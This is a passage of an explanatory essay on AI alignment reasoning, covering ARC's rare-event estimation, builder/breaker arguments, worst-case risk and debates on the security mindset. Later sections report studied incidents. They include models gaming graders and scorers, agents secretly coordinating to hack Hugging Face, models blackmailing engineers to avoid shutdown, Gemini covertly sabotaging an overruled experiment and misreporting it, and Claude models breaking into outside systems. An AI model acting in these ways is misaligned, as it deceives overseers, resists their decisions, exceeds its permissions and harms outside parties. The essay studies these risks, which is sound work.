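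The best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the event is more common, then weights each input to correct for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, it counts for a thousandth as much.

The best method based on the model's internal state came second. It splits the state just before the output into two parts, one of which points towards the chosen token, and pairs every first part with every second part. From 100,000 runs this gives 10 billion artificial states, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The two worst methods were ordinary sampling and fitting a bell curve to the internal state.

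Recombining the parts makes sense only if they are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that this can bias the estimates. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, but recombining them would produce impossible pairs such as x = 0 with x² = 1. Importance sampling has a different weakness, which is that it has to find inputs that cause the event or come close. A model could use a cryptographic hash function to make its trigger easy to recognise but infeasible to find. Hilton expects that only methods that look inside the model can handle such cases, though the experiment didn't include any.

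### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's bet

David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who doubted that anyone could allocate a budget for explanations, had a deeper worry that there was no principled line between what an explanation can accept as given and what it must explain. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and nothing inside the model explains that any further, so an explanation has to accept such facts as given. But it would be useless if it also accepted as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to. A search for explanations could also go too far, and use up its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity when the model has learned only that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth.

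Explanations that refer to goals raise a similar difficulty. We expect food in a shop because competent people have the job of putting it there, and we rarely know more than that. But if we explain a picture of a safe diamond by saying that a competent AI has the job of producing such pictures, the explanation fits equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the camera.

Hilton replied in 2025 that the objections were serious. He was especially concerned about facts that come from the data, and about small probabilities getting lost in the estimator's error. He came to agree with Matolcsi that no realistic application could avoid the first problem, but thought the problem would become more concrete once ARC could explain purely formal systems.

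By 2026 ARC had adopted the bolder aim of explaining everything that is purely a matter of computation and taking only facts about the outside world from data. For instance, if losing its queen makes a chess program 96% less likely to beat a certain opponent, ARC thinks an estimator should be able to derive this from the programs and the rules, more accurately than by playing the same amount of chess. A method that favours simple facts could learn from data that "Obama" follows "Barack", but it wouldn't adopt "this model always behaves well" as a fact, because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also no longer plans to allocate a budget among behaviours, and instead wants one explanation of the whole network, about as large as the network. It would leave unimportant details to the estimator's running time.

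This answers the objection about where to draw the line better than the earlier plan did, at least in principle. ARC acknowledges that it also requires much more, and nobody has yet produced such an explanation for a large trained network. On the objection about goals, ARC concedes that its methods can't guarantee that an AI built by an aligned AI will also be aligned.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and described the programme as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation of a trained network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network, to which he gives less than even odds. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might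 reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

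## When the working assumption is taken for a prediction

An AI system "wireheads" when it seizes its reward signal instead of doing the task that the signal was meant to reward. A breaker who raises this possibility claims only that the reward signal can't rule out a model that wireheads. Someone who reads a lot of alignment research could easily conclude that researchers expect AI systems trained by reward to wirehead. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski traces this conclusion to people mistaking a breaker's statements for confident predictions.

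Take a cleaning robot that earns a point whenever a sensor registers a clean floor. Training might produce a model that aims for clean floors or a model that aims for a sensor that registers clean floors. As long as the sensor is accurate and out of reach, both earn the same points. Let R(m) mean that model m earns full reward in training, and W(m) that m would take over the sensor if it could. The breaker's claim is

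there is an m such that R(m) and W(m)

The prediction that people mistake it for is

for every m, if R(m) then W(m)

or, more cautiously, that W(m) is very probable for the model that training actually produces. One example is enough to prove the breaker's claim, but it says nothing about probability. There may also be an m with R(m) and not W(m), and a breaker would use that one against a different plan. Demski thinks a plan that relied on models wireheading would be about as doomed as one that relied on them not doing so, because the breaker would simply start asking what happens if the model doesn't.

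The builder can try to shrink the set of wireheading models that training allows. Ordinary reward covers only the robot's actual situation, so the robot never gets evidence against the hypothesis that its goal is whatever number the sensor produces. People could also rate imagined situations and give a low score to one in which the robot tampers with the sensor. Demski credits this idea to Everitt and colleagues and considers it significant progress. But training would still allow models that would manipulate the raters, so the breaker's claim remains true of a smaller set.

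### Drawn by chance or picked by an opponent

Shlegeris admits to a similar mistake in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). He had confused arguments about a misaligned AI, which may search for gaps in its developers' defences, with arguments about gradient descent, which doesn't search for harmful models. With gradient descent, the risk depends on how common harmful models are, because a harmful model can't do anything unless training produces it.

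Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the models that training could produce is harmful, and training is equally likely to produce any of them.

| Harmful models the developer eliminates | Risk if chance draws the model | Risk if an opponent picks it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 100% |
| Half | 0.05% | 100% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 100% |
| All | 0 | 0 |

Only the last step helps against an opponent, but every step helps when the model is drawn at random, and most of the benefit then comes long before the last step.

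Once a harmful model is running, though, the model chooses what to do. Say there are 100 ways past the safeguards, the developer blocks 99, and a harmful model can reliably find the one that remains. The overall risk is still 0.1%, exactly what it was before the developer blocked anything. Halving the share of harmful models would have halved it. (Blocking gaps can still help if it makes the search slow enough for somebody to notice.)

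A low share of harmful models is less reassuring when developers train many models. If each model independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful model among 1,000 is about 63%. Suppose a company trains 1,000 models and deploys the one with the best test score, and that harmful models score best because they exploit mistakes in the test. The company then has about a 63% chance of deploying a harmful model, even though nobody wanted one, compared with 0.1% if it had picked a model at random.

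So strong selection can produce the results an opponent would, without any intent. As Yudkowsky has long argued, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". The essay *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* quotes that line and adds examples. The biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations that had few adults. Some became less fertile or took longer to mature, but in others the insects ate more of one another's eggs and larvae. In a tabletop game, the person running it wanted epic battles. The players weren't trying to spoil the game, but they discovered that under the rules, bread, garlic and a cheap healing potion made a bomb that killed every enemy.

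The essay argues that developers rely on assumptions about what a training process will teach. If an assumption is false, a more capable learner is more likely to discover the behaviour that the developers thought it couldn't learn. They would then be better off with a weaker learner, just as they would be with a weaker opponent. For example, developers might reward an AI for good code and penalise it for security holes. If it writes a hole that they can't detect, it gets full marks, and training reinforces writing undetectable holes. A commenter objected that not every false assumption works this way. A nuclear reactor can fail because of a design error without learning anything, and an intelligent system might notice that an assumption is false and do nothing about it.

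The argument is strongest where the harmful behaviour scores better. While the robot's sensor is accurate, its reward does not favour either kind of model, however long training lasts. If the sensor sometimes misses dirt, the model that aims at the sensor has an advantage, just as the human simulator in the ELK problem does when people mislabel training examples. Shlegeris's calculation is still right in such cases, but the 1 in 1,000 has to be the share after selection, which may be much larger than the share before.

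### Default or strange failure

Christiano's *My research methodology* originally described egregious misalignment as "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that should be avoidable regardless of how the facts turn out. In the comments, Yudkowsky called this a bizarre description of something both of them considered the default result of optimising for almost anything. A newcomer might conclude that training a giant model to produce outputs people rate highly wouldn't cause such a failure, since a strange failure ought to need some strange extra code. Yudkowsky thought that any simple scheme anyone could write down at the time would fail in this way, and that avoiding it was an unsolved research problem.

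Christiano reworded the sentence and explained it with an analogy. If unzipping a malicious file makes your computer record every keystroke and send the record to a stranger, the unzipping program has failed in a strange and extreme way. A programmer should be able to prevent this without knowing any deep facts about compression, but programs have security holes like this by default, unless someone works hard to keep them out. By "strange" Christiano meant that the failure is very different from what the designer wants, which makes it reasonable to hope to exclude it even in the worst case. He didn't mean that it would be rare or easy to avoid.

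Another commenter pointed out that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet anyone could make money by betting that new bridges will stay up on the day they open. The designs people build can therefore fare very differently from most possible designs. One reply was that this works only because engineers know how to design a bridge that stands, and nobody could yet do the equivalent for AI. Another was that bridges fell down quite often for thousands of years, before people had exact models.

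Christiano preferred the software analogy. If he had written some code and it was searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he would think he had made an avoidable mistake. He had no such intuition about building a bridge that never falls, even in the worst case, and asked why that would be possible. A commenter suggested that the two cases differ because some load will break any bridge, whereas an AI might have no corresponding limit.

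The two disagreed less about the worst-case problem than the argument over "strange" suggests. Their statements are of several kinds:

| Statement | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising hard for almost any goal ends in catastrophe | A claim about possible goals | Many goals that don't lead there |
| The simple training schemes available now would produce egregious misalignment | Forecast | A simple scheme that yields a very capable AI without it |
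| Improvised safety measures will work until early AI systems have transformed the situation | Forecast | Serious failures before then |
| An acceptable algorithm must leave no plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment | Design requirement | Proof that nothing can meet it, or that meeting it costs too much |
| Researchers can find such an algorithm | Forecast about research | A simple case that defeats every algorithm |

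Christiano accepted the claim about goals but denied that it implies the forecast about simple schemes, because people who build AI don't pick goals at random. He was optimistic mostly because he thought the forecast about improvised measures was much more likely to be true than Yudkowsky did. He hoped new alignment techniques would remove perhaps 25–50% of the total risk. He also said he spent a lot of time telling people in machine learning that they should be more scared, mostly using weaker versions of Yudkowsky's arguments.

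The design requirement doesn't depend on either forecast about AI. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely can adopt it, and evidence that disaster is unlikely wouldn't show that an algorithm meets it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares support their forecast of human extinction with vague theory, parables and analogies. That would be a serious fault, because a forecast of disaster needs more than a plausible story, though a parable can be enough to show that a design has a flaw.

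### Pope's objection to the security mindset

Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), argued that machine learning isn't much like computer security and that habits from one field don't carry over to the other. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a large language model usually leaves it working nearly as well as before, but swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol will probably make it produce nonsense or give it a fatal weakness. Researchers can even add together the weight changes from training a model on two different tasks and get a model that is fairly good at both.

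Pope also thought that the enormous range of conceivable minds is misleading, because real learning processes probably produce minds from only a small and much less varied part of it. This challenges the idea that most of the available models are bad. Pope also considered the security mindset a terrible way to raise children with good values, and children are the only kind of intelligent learner that people have experience teaching.

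Critics replied that children are born with a limited range of possible values and a strategy for choosing among them by learning from the people around them. Evolution gave them both, and nothing guarantees that an AI will have the same. A parent with clever, independent children may also benefit from some of the security mindset. Others pointed to the many prompts that get chatbots to break their rules. Training a chatbot is unlike writing ordinary software, but this hasn't made it easier to get the chatbot to do only what its makers want.

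Another reply was that Pope had the order of the argument wrong. The case for the security mindset starts from the claims that people can't fully specify what they want, that an imperfect specification breaks down under strong optimisation, and that a capable AI may understand people's wishes without caring about them. Anyone who accepts those claims has reason to think like a security engineer, whether or not neural networks resemble cryptographic protocols.

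Pope's examples are good evidence that neural networks tolerate disturbances not designed to do harm, but they don't show the same for disturbances that are, which can fool even an image classifier that copes well with random noise. So Pope's case is strongest against treating gradient descent as an enemy, where it supports Shlegeris's correction. It is weaker when users are trying to break a system, or if the system itself has started looking for gaps.

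### How far real systems fit the assumption

Some AI systems now search for gaps in tests and safeguards without anybody telling them to, which is part of what the imagined adversary does. They mostly do this to finish a task or get a good score rather than to harm their developers. Nobody has a good estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

The evidence closest to Demski's example concerns reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader will reward. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. Reward-seeking is milder than wireheading, since a reward-seeking model needn't try to take over the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. One task forced the model to choose between keeping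 a promise and completing its work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The breaker had claimed that reward can't rule out a model that cares about the grader. These results show that in one real training run the model moved a long way toward caring about the grader. They don't show how often o3 breaks promises, because the researchers gave the model false beliefs and a task designed to create the conflict. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation, so a model might seek reward when writing code but not in ordinary conversation. The figures also don't describe the public version of o3, which did have safety training.

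A larger incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, could break into programs. Each agent had to use one specified flaw, which was impossible in perhaps 30–40% of the tasks. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave one another messages, worked together to trick the automatic scorer, and ended up hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation organisation METR investigated with help from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. The investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

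The main model was a research model that OpenAI hadn't built to misbehave. Its agents searched for gaps as persistently as any adversary in a worst-case argument, and some gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the others. But their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, and they rarely showed interest in deceiving people. They also made a mistake that an ideal adversary wouldn't make. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the secret strings they were supposed to steal, which would have earned full marks if submitted. They spent days looking for something better because they wrongly believed the scorer would read the record of their actions.

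It is hard to estimate from this incident how often agents would attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were a few per cent at most, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in. The agents recruited and encouraged one another, so neither figure is a rate for agents working alone, and the attack is closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. METR had also agreed with OpenAI not to examine whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done anything worse, or how training had produced the behaviour.

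Other researchers set out to provoke failures. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, recall a 2025 study in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has since reported much better behaviour in the blackmail tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, managers had overruled a research agent's objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the agent, secretly sabotaged the experiment or its records in 11 of 20 runs. In one run it replaced the experiment's data with zeros, reported that everything had gone well, and admitted the change only when asked directly.

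That fits Christiano's definition of egregious misalignment fairly well, since the model deceived the people in charge and resisted their decision. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in 1 of 20 runs and the other ten models in none of their 200, though most of them sometimes interfered openly. With 20 runs per model, Gemini's true rate in this scenario could be from about 34% to 74%, and a model that showed no covert sabotage in its runs could still have a true rate of up to about 14%. The researchers had developed the scenario by trying it on particular models, including Gemini, so they warn against ranking models by the results, because a different version might have led a different model to covert sabotage. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. In some of the study's other failures, the model was too obedient. GPT-5.5, for example, helped a company founder hide a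 suspicious payment from investors.

Anthropic found seven runs of security exercises, across four incidents, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious, which makes the rate about one in 69 million. But most of those transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity. Six of the seven runs came from a set of about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude might have had internet access during a security test, a rate of about one in 24,000. When Anthropic rebuilt part of the worst incident as a simulation, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time.

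These figures are compatible because they measure different things. None of them is the rate for ordinary use, which would require knowing how often ordinary users put a model in a position like this. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, but it found reckless behaviour and a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. Its pre-release tests hadn't revealed how serious the problem was. Anthropic considers designing tests that represent real use an open research problem.

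### Dismissing a result because its scenario is unlikely

People also make the opposite mistake and reject a worst-case result because they don't expect its scenario to happen. Failure stories are easy to reject this way. In *My research methodology*, Christiano expects them to feel stranger as they become more concrete. A story with five independent details, each with a one-in-five chance of being right, has a one-in-3,125 chance of being right as a whole. But the details are there to check that the story is coherent. The flaw it exposes may appear in thousands of other stories, and the flaw is at least as probable as any one of them.

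In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents communicated through the names of folders in a software cache, signed some of their messages cryptographically, and hacked another company to learn about a scorer that wasn't reading their records. Few people would have taken a prediction of this seriously in early 2026. But nobody needed to predict those details to worry that an agent with an impossible task might attack the scoring instead.

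In Demski's probabilistic version of the builder-breaker game, an improbable counterexample can still show that the breaker could easily describe many more like it, which together are too probable to ignore. The builder then has to address all of them.

Low probability is a good objection to a forecast or a demand for expensive protection. If a flaw has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a loss of $1 billion, the expected loss is $100,000. On that basis, a developer should pay $10,000 to remove it but not $10 million, unless the loss would be so ruinous that expected loss is a poor guide. The flaw still exists even if the loss is unlikely, and the probability estimate may depend on the assumption that the result called into question.

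Critics can fairly call the ELK report's Bayes-net case unrealistic, for example, but it still shows that labels on easy questions can't rule out the human simulator. A developer who dismisses the case and relies on the labels needs some other reason to expect an honest reporter, such as evidence about which kind of reporter training tends to produce.
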